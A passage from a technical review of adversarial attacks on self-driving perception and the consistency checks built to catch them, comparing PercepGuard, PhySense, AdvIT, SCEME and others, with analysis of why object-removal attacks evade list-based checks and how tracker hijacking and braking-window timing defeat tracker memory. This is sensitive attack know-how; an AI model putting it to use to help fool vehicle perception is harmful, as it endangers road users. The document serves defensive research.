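The relative velocity matters less because the track already contains much of it. For a camera with focal length $f$, an object of height $H$ at distance $d$ has a box of height $h \approx fH/d$. It follows that

$$\frac{1}{h}\frac{dh}{dt} = -\frac{1}{d}\frac{dd}{dt}$$

so the rate at which the box grows gives the closing speed as a fraction of the distance. For the stopped car 60 metres ahead of an ego vehicle at 15 metres per second, the box initially grows at a rate of 25% per second. The ego vehicle's own speed can't be worked out from the boxes in this way, which makes it more valuable as evidence.

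Man and colleagues credit the speed data with raising the detection rate from 85.67% to 99.35%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from real video with five object classes and the second from a simulator with three. The false alarm rate in the simulator was also higher, at about 8%, and the speed data barely changed it.

Speed helps the check most when the mislabelled car is moving. The stopped car would approach at the same speed as a person standing in the lane, so the check would again have to rely on the shape and position of the box.

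PercepGuard is no longer purely a single-sensor check when it uses speed data. The speed sensor measures only the ego vehicle, but LiDAR adds a second source of evidence about the object. The check still starts from a detected object, because the added data only supplements a bounding box, and the network has nothing to process until the detector produces one.

### Road tests and retests

For their road tests, Man and colleagues mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a pickup truck and a projector in the car behind it. They displayed either pictures of people and stop signs or patches designed to fool the detector. The version of PercepGuard that uses the ego vehicle's speed caught 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

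PercepGuard caught every adaptive attack on the road, partly because real patches made the detector's boxes jump around more than simulated ones did. However, the monitor could only fit the smallest of the three patch sizes, and PercepGuard had also done well against that size in simulation. The tests took place in a car park and on a quiet campus street, and the outdoor tests were run only at night because sunlight washed out both displays.

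Other researchers got less favourable results with PercepGuard. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, measured a detection rate of 95.9% but a false alarm rate of 23.3%. Their attacks did not work in every frame, which left gaps in some tracks. An object then seemed to jump, PercepGuard treated the jump as speed, and it classed some cyclists as vehicles. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), a paper on defensive patches, also retested PercepGuard on 147 sequences of cars relabelled as pedestrians and reports an F1 score of 0.781, where 1 would mean that PercepGuard caught every attack without a false alarm.

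PercepGuard also misses errors that leave the label and the general pattern of movement intact. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts an object's boxes slightly, so the car predicts the wrong path for it. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes. Similarly, *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on camera drones that makes a followed person's box shrink believably, so the drone flies closer. Man and colleagues built PercepGuard to catch misclassification. They expect it to catch some creation attacks too, but say it does not apply to removal.

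Researchers have built similar checks for LiDAR. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) presents 3D-TC2, which checks detected objects for consistency over time. It identified 98% of phantom cars.

### Adding size, texture and neighbours

PhySense, the defence that Yu and colleagues proposed, uses much more evidence about each object than its track. It first converts the camera detector's flat boxes into three-dimensional ones, then works out each object's velocity and acceleration from its successive positions. After that it collects four kinds of evidence:

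- Size: how common the object's dimensions are in each class, according to existing datasets.
- Texture: whether eight small areas of the surface look more like, say, metal or clothing.
- Behaviour: what the object is doing, such as turning left, according to a recurrent network trained on 13,857 labelled examples.
- Interactions: how the object and its neighbours respond to each other, according to a set of rules.

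The last kind of check uses the behaviour of nearby vehicles as evidence of what an object is. A mislabelled car is still physically there, so the driver behind it still matches its speed and keeps a distance.

PhySense represents the scene as a network in which each detected object is a node and each interaction is a link. It then looks for the set of labels that best fits all the evidence together. In simplified notation, it maximises

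$$\sum_{k} \big[a_k(y_k) + b_k(y_k)\big] + \sum_{(k,j)} r_{kj}(y_k, y_j)$$

where $y_k$ is the proposed label for object $k$, $a_k$ measures how well that label fits the object's size and texture, $b_k$ does the same for its behaviour, and $r_{kj}$ covers its interaction with object $j$. If the best label differs from the detector's, PhySense raises an alarm and proposes its own label as a correction.

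In tests on two public datasets and simulated video, PhySense detected more than 99% of mislabelled objects and gave the right label to at least 98%. The false alarm rate was about 5% on one dataset and in simulation, and zero on the other dataset. Size was the most important evidence. Without it, the share of correct labels fell from 98.3% to 70.2%. Results were slightly worse in 8.6 hours of driving with a Tesla Model 3, mainly because passing traffic sometimes blocked the view.

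Yu and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on PhySense. The first tried to disrupt the texture and behaviour analysis, and 12% of its patterns evaded PhySense at least once. The second used the outputs of the detector and PhySense as feedback, and 7% of its patterns evaded PhySense at least once. The third tried to exploit PhySense's reuse of labels from earlier frames, and it never succeeded. These results partly reflect the difficulty of the search, because an attacker can't calculate directly how each pixel affects PhySense, so Yu and colleagues used trial and error. They accept that an attacker with enough time and computing power could do better.

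The tests covered only objects that the detector had found and then mislabelled. In a small additional experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced the camera detector with a LiDAR detector from Apollo, and accuracy fell to 85.6%. They traced the drop to objects that the LiDAR detector had missed in untampered point clouds.

### Comparing movement with appearance

*Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) describes a more recent defence that combines the two kinds of evidence at an earlier stage. Its network takes each object's box, label and track, along with the features the detector computed inside the box, and separates the object's movement into a slow trend and rapid jitter. The network uses the jitter, which most trackers treat as noise, as evidence of an attack, because physical attacks tend to make boxes unstable. Man and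 colleagues had noticed this instability on the road.

For every frame, the network produces two sets of class probabilities, $P_{\text{vis}}$ from appearance and $P_{\text{kin}}$ from movement. It measures their disagreement with a quantity called TAME energy (for "trajectory–appearance mutual exclusion"), which is equivalent to

$$E = \sum_y \big(P_{\text{kin}}(y) - P_{\text{vis}}(y)\big)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{kin}}(y)}{P_{\text{vis}}(y)}$$

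If $E$ exceeds 0.2, the defence treats the object as under attack and replaces its appearance-based label with the movement-based one. Suppose there are only two classes, and appearance gives "person" 70% and "car" 30%, while movement gives the reverse. Then $E \approx 0.68$, and the label changes to "car". If movement instead gave "person" 60%, $E$ would be about 0.04 and the label would stay "person". Hard braking can push $E$ over the threshold briefly, whereas an effective patch keeps it above the threshold.

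On the nuScenes dataset, this defence restored the right label in 92.1% of cases, against 86.5% for PhySense, and took less than half the time. Under the most effective adaptive attack, its success rate fell to 72.4%. It also needs reasonably reliable tracking, and the adaptive attackers in its tests could not interfere with the tracker. PhySense, like PercepGuard, scored lower in a competitor's test than in its original one. Yu and colleagues had reported about 98% for PhySense on the same dataset, though with a different detector and different patch sizes.

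### Comparing two results from the same camera

Some checks compare two complete sets of results instead of examining each object separately. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) does this for video using optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image moved between two frames. It uses the flow to shift the pixels of an earlier frame to where they should be now, producing a "pseudo frame" that should closely resemble the current one. It then runs the same detector on both frames and compares the results.

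To compare the results, AdvIT takes each box $P_i$ in the pseudo frame and finds the box $T_j$ in the current frame that overlaps it most, ignoring the labels. The consistency score is the average of these overlaps:

$$C_{\text{flow}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \text{IoU}(P_i, T_j)$$

If three boxes in the pseudo frame have best overlaps of 0.9, 0.8 and 0, the score is 0.57. A low score indicates an attack.

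The method works because the attacks in these tests altered each frame separately, with faint patterns that depended on exact pixel values. Shifting the pixels spoils the pattern from the earlier frame, so the detector gives a different result. Xiao and colleagues detected more than 95% of attacked frames, and almost as many when the attacker knew about the check. In the supplement, they measured how reliably the score separated attacked frames from normal ones, on a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is chance. Stronger patterns were harder to detect. With one earlier frame, reliability fell from 98.3% for the faintest pattern to 83.5% for the strongest. Using five earlier frames raised reliability for the strongest pattern to about 95%.

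Man and colleagues point out, however, that a patch on a car moves with the car, so the optical flow carries the patch to the right place in the pseudo frame. The detector then makes the same mistake in both frames, and AdvIT finds no inconsistency.

A newer check uses two networks on a single image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared an object detector with a segmentation network, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. Two results match if they have the same label and, for example, an IoU above 0.5. With $M$ matches among $N_{\text{det}}$ objects from the detector and $N_{\text{seg}}$ from the segmentation network, their score simplifies to

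$$C_{\text{task}} = \frac{2M}{N_{\text{det}} + N_{\text{seg}}}$$

An object that only one network finds therefore lowers the score. The best pairs of networks separated attacked images from normal ones almost perfectly, reaching 99.9% on the same kind of scale. Similar networks often made good pairs. An attack on one usually harmed the other too, but the two made different mistakes.

These attacks altered the whole image and caused many errors at once. Hiding a single car would be much harder to notice. If both networks normally find the same ten objects and an attack makes the detector miss one, the score drops only from 1 to 0.95. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit warn that for one of the detectors, even a threshold of 0.75 would cause false alarms, because the two networks often disagree about normal images.

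Other checks do not use detected objects. *AD$^2$* (2026) proposes a classifier that takes images from several cameras with overlapping views and learns to recognise irregularities between the views or between successive moments.

### What each check needs

The table lists the inputs of each check, including any objects that a detector or another network must supply.

| Check | Sensor data | Detected objects it needs | What it compares |
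|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | None directly | The object's track and class | The detector's class with the class predicted from the track |
| PercepGuard with speed data | Ego speed and the object's relative speed | The object's track and class | The same two classes, with speed as extra evidence |
| PhySense | Camera images | The object's boxes and class over time, and those of its neighbours | The detector's class with the class that best fits the whole scene |
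| Trajectory–appearance defence | The detector's internal image features | The object's box, class and track | Class probabilities from appearance and from movement |
| 3D-TC2 | LiDAR scans | LiDAR objects over time | Detections at successive moments |
| AdvIT | Current and earlier video frames | Boxes in the current frame and the pseudo frame | The positions of the two sets of boxes |
| Detector and segmentation network | One camera image | Objects from both networks | The positions and classes of the two sets of objects |
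| AD$^2$ | Images from several cameras over time | None | Overlapping views and successive images |

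## Why an undetected object leaves these checks nothing to test

Man and colleagues concede that no existing single-sensor consistency check, including PercepGuard, applies to removal attacks, because "the features needed for verification do not exist for undetected objects". Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in a competing paper, *VisionGuard*, that PercepGuard and AdvIT miss hiding attacks "since there are no targets for feature extraction".

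*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) gives a related reason for treating removal as the more basic problem. Other software can recheck a wrongly labeled box by cropping that part of the image and classifying it again, but it can't do this if the detector never produced a box.

All three papers state in a few sentences that an undetected object leaves these checks nothing to test. This is true of PercepGuard but not of every single-sensor check, so the number of sensors can't fully explain why such checks miss removal attacks.

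### A hidden car in PercepGuard's loop

PercepGuard runs a separate loop for each object, which advances only when a new box arrives. In the stopped-car example, a camera at 30 frames per second records 120 frames before the collision. Suppose an attack keeps the car off the object list in all 120.

At the moment of impact, the frame counter $t$ is still zero and the running summary $g$ still has its initial value. PercepGuard can't raise an alarm, because $t$ never reaches the minimum and there are no classes $c$ and $c'$ to compare. Retraining the network wouldn't help, because its calculation never runs.

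The missing car does not affect the loops for other objects, because each loop compares an object's class only with that object's own track.

Han and colleagues tested PercepGuard on SLAP, an attack that hides a stop sign by projecting light onto it. They used 45 simulated runs of ten seconds each and counted a run as detected if PercepGuard flagged any part of it. PercepGuard detected none of them. It detected every run of ShapeShifter, an attack that made the detector mistake the stop sign for a speed-limit sign. The ShapeShifter result is a little surprising, since both kinds of sign stand still at the roadside, and Han and colleagues give no false alarm rate for PercepGuard in this comparison. The SLAP result is more convincing, because a single alarm in ten seconds would have counted as a detection.

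### The argument in general form

The general argument below is a reconstruction that appears in none of these papers. It has two parts, and the first covers checks that test each detected object separately. Let $D$ be the object list, and let $h(d)$ be 1 if the test finds object $d$ suspicious and 0 otherwise. The check raises an alarm if at least one object is suspicious:

$$A(D) = \max_{d \in D} h(d)$$

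with $A = 0$ for an empty list. If a removal attack shortens the list to $D' \subset D$, then $A(D') \le A(D)$. The attack can silence an alarm but cannot cause one.

Suppose there are three cars on the road and the check wrongly flags each one with 5% probability, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14.3\%$. If an attacker hides one car, the chance falls to $1 - 0.95^2 \approx 9.8\%$. The check is therefore less likely to raise an alarm during the attack than without it. If the hidden car was the only object, the chance is zero.

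Some checks compare objects with each other, so removing one may change the results for the rest. The second part of the argument covers these too, as long as the object list is their only input. Let $L(s)$ be the list that the perception system produces for a scene $s$. Compare an attacked scene $s_a$, in which the stopped car is there but hidden, with a scene $s_0$ in which the lane really is clear. If $L(s_a) = L(s_0)$, then for any check $f$

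$$f(L(s_a)) = f(L(s_0))$$

because the same input gives the same output. Imagine 1,000 attacked scenes, each paired with a normal scene that yields the same list. If the check raises 50 false alarms in the normal scenes, it also raises 50 alarms in the attacked ones, so its detection rate and its false alarm rate are both 5%. An engineer who makes the threshold stricter might get 400 alarms in each group. Retraining changes which lists trigger an alarm, but it can't separate two identical lists. Nor would random decisions help, since the probability of an alarm would still be the same for both scenes.

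If a check is equally likely to raise an alarm whether or not an object has been removed, its alarms carry no information about removals. For example, if an attack has hidden a car in one of every 10,000 scenes, the same share of the scenes the check flags will contain a hidden car.

Control engineers established the same principle for systems such as power grids and water networks. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) shows that an attack is undetectable if the system could have produced the same measurements in normal operation. The paper's theorems concern linear systems and driving is nonlinear, but this conclusion requires only that the monitor always gives the same answer to the same input.

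When applied to driving, the argument depends on three assumptions: the check uses only the object list, the removal is complete, and it lasts from the first frame in which the detector would otherwise have found the object. Even if all three hold, the argument covers only scenes with identical lists, so a check might still catch a removal when the lists differ.

### Whether the other objects can imply a missing one

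Removing an object may leave a list that rarely occurs in normal driving. A check could then do better than chance by flagging unusual lists. How much better depends on how far the two sets of lists differ:

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_D \big|P_{\text{attack}}(D) - P_{\text{normal}}(D)\big|$$

$P_{\text{attack}}(D)$ is the share of attacked scenes that produce the list $D$, and $P_{\text{normal}}(D)$ is the share of normal scenes that do. Suppose only two lists are possible, an ordinary one and an odd one, and the odd one appears in 10% of normal scenes and 30% of attacked scenes. A check that flags the odd list has a detection rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10%. No check based on the list can have a detection rate more than 20 percentage points above its false alarm rate.

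*Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a check of this kind, SCENE-BERT. It turns the object list into a sentence in which each word gives one object's class and its position on a three-by-three grid. A language model trained on normal scenes then covers each word in turn and estimates how well the covered object fits with the others. The lowest estimate is the image's score, and a low score triggers an alarm. A hidden object has no word of its own, but its absence can make other objects harder to predict. For example, a chair might fit less well without the dining table beside it.

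Yin and colleagues tested SCENE-BERT with two detectors on two collections of everyday photographs. The table gives the probability that SCENE-BERT ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Collection | Objects per image | Misclassification | Creation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 2.3 | 0.88–0.89 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.74 |
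| MS COCO | 7.7 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.85–0.88 | 0.55 |

Removal is clearly the hardest attack for SCENE-BERT to detect, and on the more crowded photographs the detector does little better than chance. Yin and colleagues explain that hiding one object among many usually makes little difference to how well the others fit together.

The 0.74 may also overstate how well the method would work in practice. The test excluded photographs with only one object, because the method needs several. An attack that hides one of two objects leaves a one-object list, which would be rare among the normal images in such a test but is common on real roads.

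SCENE-BERT's consistency score starts at 1, the best possible value, and each object on the list can only lower it. If the stopped car was the only object and an attack hides it, the list is empty and the scene keeps a perfect score.

Traffic may offer better clues than photographs. If three cars in a row swerve around a patch of road that looks empty, something is probably there, and the object list contains the positions and speeds needed to detect the swerving. PhySense already uses interactions between vehicles, but only to check the labels of listed objects. A check for unexplained swerving seems worth trying, though it wouldn't work without other traffic and could raise false alarms when drivers swerve around potholes.

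### Attacks that fail in some frames

Few attacks based on printed patterns or odd-shaped objects hide something in every frame. Han and colleagues examined nine published attacks and report that none worked consistently over time. A patch has to work at many sizes and angles as the car approaches. The usual method for making patches more robust treats all sizes within a range as equally likely, but when Han and colleagues drove towards a real stop sign from 50 metres away, the sign was small in the vast majority of the 1,470 frames they recorded.

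If an attack succeeds in 95% of frames and each frame is independent, it has a $0.95^{70}$ chance of succeeding in 70 frames in a row, or just under 3%. Han and colleagues prove a similar but more elaborate result, that the chance of continuous success falls exponentially with the number of frames. But successive frames are nearly identical, so failures tend to cluster, and long runs of success are more likely than they would be if frames were independent. Laser attacks on LiDAR also don't need a pattern that works from every angle, and the strongest can hide a car almost continuously for several seconds.

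A few detections would not be enough for PercepGuard to catch the attack. If the detector finds the stopped car in 5% of the 120 frames, it produces about six boxes, and PercepGuard needs only about five. The tracker probably couldn't link them across the long gaps. Even if it did, the detector would correctly label the boxes "car", and the car would move through the image as a stopped car should. The class PercepGuard infers from that motion would match the detector's label, so there would be no reason for an alarm.

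PercepGuard might still raise an alarm by accident because of gaps in the track, as it did in the retest by Yu and colleagues. SLAP also tends to let some detections through, with a reported success rate of 77% to 89.5%, yet PercepGuard detected none of the SLAP runs. Intermittent detections help only if the check treats the gaps themselves as suspicious.

Removal is also incomplete if an attack only pushes the stopped car's score below the detection threshold. The detector still produces a low-scoring candidate box for the car, while on a clear road it might produce none there. A check with access to the candidates could therefore distinguish the two scenes, even though the final list of detections is the same for both.

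However, detectors also produce many low-scoring candidates where there is no object. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from attacked objects by running ten randomly varied versions of the same camera detector. The versions disagree more about an attacked object than about an ordinary false detection, because a patch that works on some of them fails on others.

In a test with patches on stop signs, the attack succeeded in 72.8% of frames against the original detector. When Wu and colleagues accepted every object that any of the ten versions reported, the success rate fell to 19.5%, but average precision on normal images also fell, from 56.2 to 42.4. Keeping only the low-scoring candidates with the most disagreement raised average precision to 54.1 and, they report, kept the protection. The method takes about 13 times as long as running the original detector once.

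### Objects detected before the attack works

Wu and colleagues also found that an undefended detector detected the patched stop signs steadily from a distance but lost them as the car came closer. The current list of detected objects may then match that of an empty road, even though earlier lists include the sign. Pasqualetti and colleagues draw the same distinction between static monitors, which ignore how measurements relate over time, and dynamic monitors, which use those relationships. To fool a dynamic monitor, an attacker needs measurements that fit the system's behaviour at every moment, which is much harder.

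An attacker can avoid this problem if the object never gets onto the list. The car might be stopped just beyond a bend, or the attack might start before the car comes within the detector's range. Then the whole sequence of lists can match that of an empty road, so remembering earlier lists doesn't help.

### Single-sensor checks that use more than the list

The easiest assumption for a designer to change is that a check uses only the object list. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) changed it in *Connecting the Dots* with SCEME, a camera-based check that examines region proposals. A hiding attack on a two-stage detector usually leaves the proposal around the object in place and makes the second stage classify that proposal as background or give it a low score. In their tests, more than 99% of the hidden objects still had a proposal.

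SCEME trains a small neural network for each class, including background, to compress and reconstruct the features of normal regions. If the detector labels a region containing a car as "background", the background network reconstructs it badly, and the large error triggers an alarm. For individual regions, SCEME scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on removal, on the same scale as the table above. Yin and colleagues later scored whole images from PASCAL VOC with the same detector and got 0.95 for SCEME, against 0.74 for SCENE-BERT.

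Most of this advantage seems to come from the hidden object itself. When Li and colleagues removed the features that explicitly describe how a region relates to its surroundings, the scores fell only slightly, to between 0.95 and 0.98, though the remaining features still contain some information about the surroundings. Li and colleagues also considered a simpler check based on which classes of object tend to appear together, but called it "inapplicable" to hiding attacks because background has no co-occurrence statistics.

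SCEME works only if the detector still produces a proposal for the object. Li and colleagues assumed that nobody attacks the proposal stage, because they knew of no such attacks at the time. *PLA-LiDAR* has since attacked LiDAR detectors in a similar way, by suppressing proposals near the target. SCEME also can't work with one-stage detectors such as YOLO, which produce no proposals.

Other checks examine the sensor data directly. DetectorGuard uses the camera image to estimate where objects are likely to be, and raises an alarm if the detector has no box there. In the test by Han and colleagues, it caught 71.1% of the SLAP runs, although Xiang and Mittal designed it for small patches and SLAP covers the whole sign. PercepGuard, which also uses a camera, caught none. A LiDAR check in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) searches the point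 cloud for the shadows of hidden objects. This check also needs some evidence of the object to survive the attack. Cao and colleagues found that it fails against their deletion attack because it relies on finding points near the shadow.

A check can also start from a place on the road, so it doesn't need a detected object. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a system that works out where an unseen object would change the driving plan, then runs a detector on that part of the camera image. In one example, the first pass missed a car parked partly in the lane with a person at its open boot. The second pass found the car, and the system slowed down. The first miss was an ordinary detection error, not an attack, and a strong patch might fool the second detector too.

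Man and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they say existing single-sensor checks don't apply to removal. They even compared PercepGuard with SCEME, though only on misclassification. Han and colleagues' objection to AdvIT is also too strong. If the attack fails in AdvIT's pseudo frame, AdvIT can detect it because the hidden car appears in one set of results and not the other. However, a patch on the car may well work in both.

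A check that uses several sensors can still miss a removed object. Man and colleagues suggest using LiDAR to check the distance to objects that the camera perceives. If that comparison covers only the camera's detections, it will skip a car that the camera detector missed, so it also has to start from what the LiDAR finds. The same problem arises if a check receives only the merged list of objects from a fusion rule like the one Cao and colleagues tested in Autoware, because a car hidden from the LiDAR is missing from that list even if the camera detector found it in every frame.

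## When the object was seen before it vanished

An attack can hide the stopped car from the moment it comes into range, or it can begin after the detector has found the car. As the previous section explained, a check that uses only the object lists can't detect a car hidden from first sight. If the detector finds the car and then loses it, the tracker still has a track from which to predict the car's position in the next frame, and an empty road contradicts that prediction. Whether this contradiction helps depends on how long the tracker keeps the track and on what the ego vehicle does when the detections stop.

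### How a tracker confirms, predicts and forgets

Most trackers follow a similar routine, starting a track after $H$ detections and ending it after $R$ missed frames. *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019) describes this routine for three-dimensional boxes, and *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes it for cameras.

1. The detector reports a box that matches no existing track. The tracker holds it as a candidate, because a single box may be a false detection.
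2. If matching boxes arrive for $H$ frames in a row, the tracker creates a track with a position $x$ and a velocity $v$.
3. For each new frame, the tracker moves the object on by one frame's travel, which gives the prediction $\hat{x}_t = x_{t-1} + v_{t-1}\,\Delta t$.
4. If a new box at position $z_t$ overlaps the prediction well enough, the tracker corrects itself: $x_t = \hat{x}_t + K(z_t - \hat{x}_t)$. The weight $K$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the tracker relies more on the detector than on its own prediction. The velocity gets a similar correction.
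5. If no box matches, the prediction stands and the count of misses goes up by one. A later match resets the count to zero.
6. When the count reaches $R$, the tracker deletes the track.

Trackers wait before deleting a track because an object that has left the scene looks the same at first as one the detector has missed. The most common deletion rule is to count misses, according to *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024). SimpleTrack, like ByteTrack, lets a low-confidence box prevent a track from being deleted. This should help against a patch that only lowers the car's score, but not against a laser attack that removes all the car's points.

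### How far the car drives before it forgets

At speed $v$ and $f$ frames per second, the ego vehicle covers

$$d = \frac{vR}{f}$$

between the last detection and the deletion of the track. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation to set $H$ to 0.2 seconds' worth of frames and $R$ to two seconds' worth, which gives 6 and 60 at 30 frames per second. Real systems often forget sooner. The other settings in the table come from *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), and the distances are for an ego vehicle at 15 metres per second.

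| Tracker | $H$ | $R$ | Distance at 10 frames/s | Distance at 30 frames/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 4 | 6 | 9 m | 3 m |
| Autoware.AI, an older Autoware | 3 | 5 | 7.5 m | 2.5 m |
| A research tracker | 4 | 40 | 60 m | 20 m |
| Two-second recommendation | 0.2 s | 2 s | 30 m | 30 m |

In an example with the two-second setting at 30 frames per second, the detector first reports the stopped car at 63 metres, and six frames later, at 60 metres, the car has a track. An attack then makes every later detection fail, but the tracker keeps the track for another 60 frames. If the ego vehicle holds its speed, it is 30 metres from the stopped car when the track disappears and would reach it two seconds later.

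A working planner would already be braking for the predicted car. At the gentle 1.9 m/s² of the original example, the ego vehicle would have slowed to about 11 metres per second and be 34 metres away when the track ended, and the planner would then have no reason to keep braking. Emergency braking at 7.5 m/s² would have stopped the vehicle within the same two seconds. The tracker's memory is therefore long enough to prevent this collision, but only if the planner brakes hard while the track exists. Apollo's six frames last 0.2 seconds at this frame rate, which is too short for braking to matter much.

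*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a similar scene as a safety case. Its tracker loses the stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash.

### How reliably detection has to fail

With $R = 60$, an attack that only erases boxes has to work for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues put the required success rate at more than 98%, since one detection in every 60 frames would keep the track alive. In 2019 they knew of no attack that came close to that rate.

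The length of an attack's longest unbroken run of successes matters more than its average success rate, as does where on the approach that run falls. An attack that works continuously for two seconds and then fails for the next two would delete the track, even though its average success rate is 50%.

Jia and colleagues also found an attack that bypasses the tracker's memory, which they call tracker hijacking. The attack erases the real box and produces a false one slightly to the side, close enough to match the car's track. The tracker's correction step then gives the track a false sideways velocity, and the track drifts away from the car. When normal detection resumes, the real car no longer matches its old track and must be detected repeatedly before the tracker creates a new one. On 20 dashcam clips, three attacked frames were enough in nearly every case, whereas only erasing the box succeeded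 at most about 25% of the time unless it lasted for $R$ frames. The experiment altered recorded video, so it does not show that a printed patch could do the same.

The delay after a hijacking lasts only six frames at 30 frames per second, during which the ego vehicle travels 3 metres. Hijacking is a bigger problem for a defence that watches for lost tracks, because the track doesn't end when the car vanishes. The track list still contains a car, which appears to be moving out of the lane.

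Wang and colleagues later tested whether the simpler erasing attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They printed signs carrying three published attack patterns, measured how often four detectors found them at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and controls. The most effective attack hid the sign from its detector 71% of the time, averaged over distance. None of the attacks made the car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. They worked best far from the sign, where a missed detection did little harm. In one case the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames when the car was 15 to 20 metres away.

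The results so far agree with those of Jia and colleagues. Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to target the stretch of road between where the sign can first be detected and where the car must start braking. The average violation rate rose from zero to around 70%. The redesigned attack on one detector, YOLOv5, caused violations in 10% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. The rate rose with speed because a faster car must start braking farther from the sign, where the attack works better.

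Keeping tracks for longer made almost no difference to this attack. At 35 mph with hard braking, the car ran the sign in 90% to 100% of runs, whether the tracker allowed 5, 6 or 40 missed frames before deleting a track. The tracker probably never created a track for the sign. Beyond 20 metres, roughly the braking distance, the attack hid the sign in at least 93% of frames. These trackers need three or four detections in a row to create a track, and such a sequence would have been very rare because the simulation dropped detections at random. An attack that works early enough therefore prevents the tracker from creating a track for an object it could otherwise have tracked.

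Laser attacks on LiDAR can also last long enough for the tracker to delete an object it was already tracking. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues measured a 98% miss rate over 15 seconds. At ten scans per second, that would mean about three detections in 150 scans, with at least one gap of 37 or more consecutive scans without a detection. Apollo and Autoware.AI would delete the track long before such a gap ended.

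### Cars that remember where a sign was

Some production cars retain a detected sign for much longer than any tracker in the table retains an object. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested sign recognition in four recent car models from best-selling brands in the United States. The researchers showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited 20 to 60 seconds and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars retained the sign in every trial. They appear to store the sign's type and location until they pass that location, however long that takes.

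To defeat such a memory, an attack must hide the sign at every moment when the car could register it. Divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let $f_j$ be the attack's success rate in stretch $j$. If the stretches are independent, the chances of hiding a real sign all the way and of making a false one appear are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{create}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

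With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, hiding works 3% of the time and creation 97%. Memory therefore makes missed signs less likely and phantom signs more likely, much as a more sensitive detector does. Three published hiding attacks, tested outdoors with the attacker having full knowledge of the detector, had average per-frame success rates between 47% and 87%. Under the formula, their success rates over a whole approach fall to between 5% and 45%.

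In tests on actual cars, 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, car and sign had no effect in any of three runs, and the other two worked every time. The results only weakly support Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the cars' memory of signs is a major reason most attacks failed. Both successful attacks were on a car with this memory, and no attack worked on the one car without it. The researchers had no access to the cars' detectors and designed the attack patterns on public ones, so many patterns may not have fooled the commercial detectors. The cars also approached at only 5 mph, which gave them far more time to detect the sign than they would have in traffic.

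Storing an object's location works for a stop sign because the sign stays where it is. If the ego vehicle stored a stopped car's location in the same way, it would keep braking for that car after the car had driven off. To delete the stored location safely, the ego vehicle would need evidence that the spot was clear, and a detector under attack can't provide that evidence.

### Treating a lost track as an alarm

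The tracker's memory keeps a vanished object on the list for a while but raises no alarm. A check could raise one whenever a track ends without an innocent explanation, and two such explanations are fairly easy to test. If the object left the view, its predicted position should lie outside the image. If something blocked it, the list should usually contain another object in front of it. Neither explanation fits the stopped car in an otherwise empty lane, so only an ordinary miss or an attack remains.

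Wu and colleagues use this idea in an on-demand mode of AdROD, their defence that compares varied versions of a detector. Normally only the original detector runs, alongside a tracker. A box that shrinks before it disappears probably belongs to an object driving away or passing behind something, while one that vanishes at full size counts as an abrupt loss. The tracker keeps predicting the lost object's position for three frames. If the detector still hasn't found it, AdROD starts the varied detectors and accepts only detections that match the prediction.

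The three-frame wait is a compromise between limiting successful attacks and limiting how often the extra detectors run. In an outdoor test with a patched stop sign, the attack succeeded in 3.3% of frames with a one-frame wait, 5.8% with three frames and 7.9% with five. But with the one-frame wait, almost every momentary miss started the extra detectors. During a three-frame wait, the ego vehicle drives 1.5 metres at 30 frames per second (0.1 seconds) and 4.5 metres at 10 frames per second.

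Shrinkage is also an imperfect test for occlusion. A lorry crossing just in front of the stopped car at 10 metres per second would cover the car's 1.8-metre width in 0.18 seconds. That is about five frames at 30 frames per second but fewer than two at 10 frames per second, which leaves hardly any frames in which to see the box shrink.

In simulation, the on-demand mode prevented every missed stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h the car occasionally ran the stop sign because the sign appeared in too few frames for the tracker to establish a track. Wu and colleagues concede that the mode may never start if the patch works from the moment the sign comes into view, and they suggest running the extra detectors periodically as a fallback.

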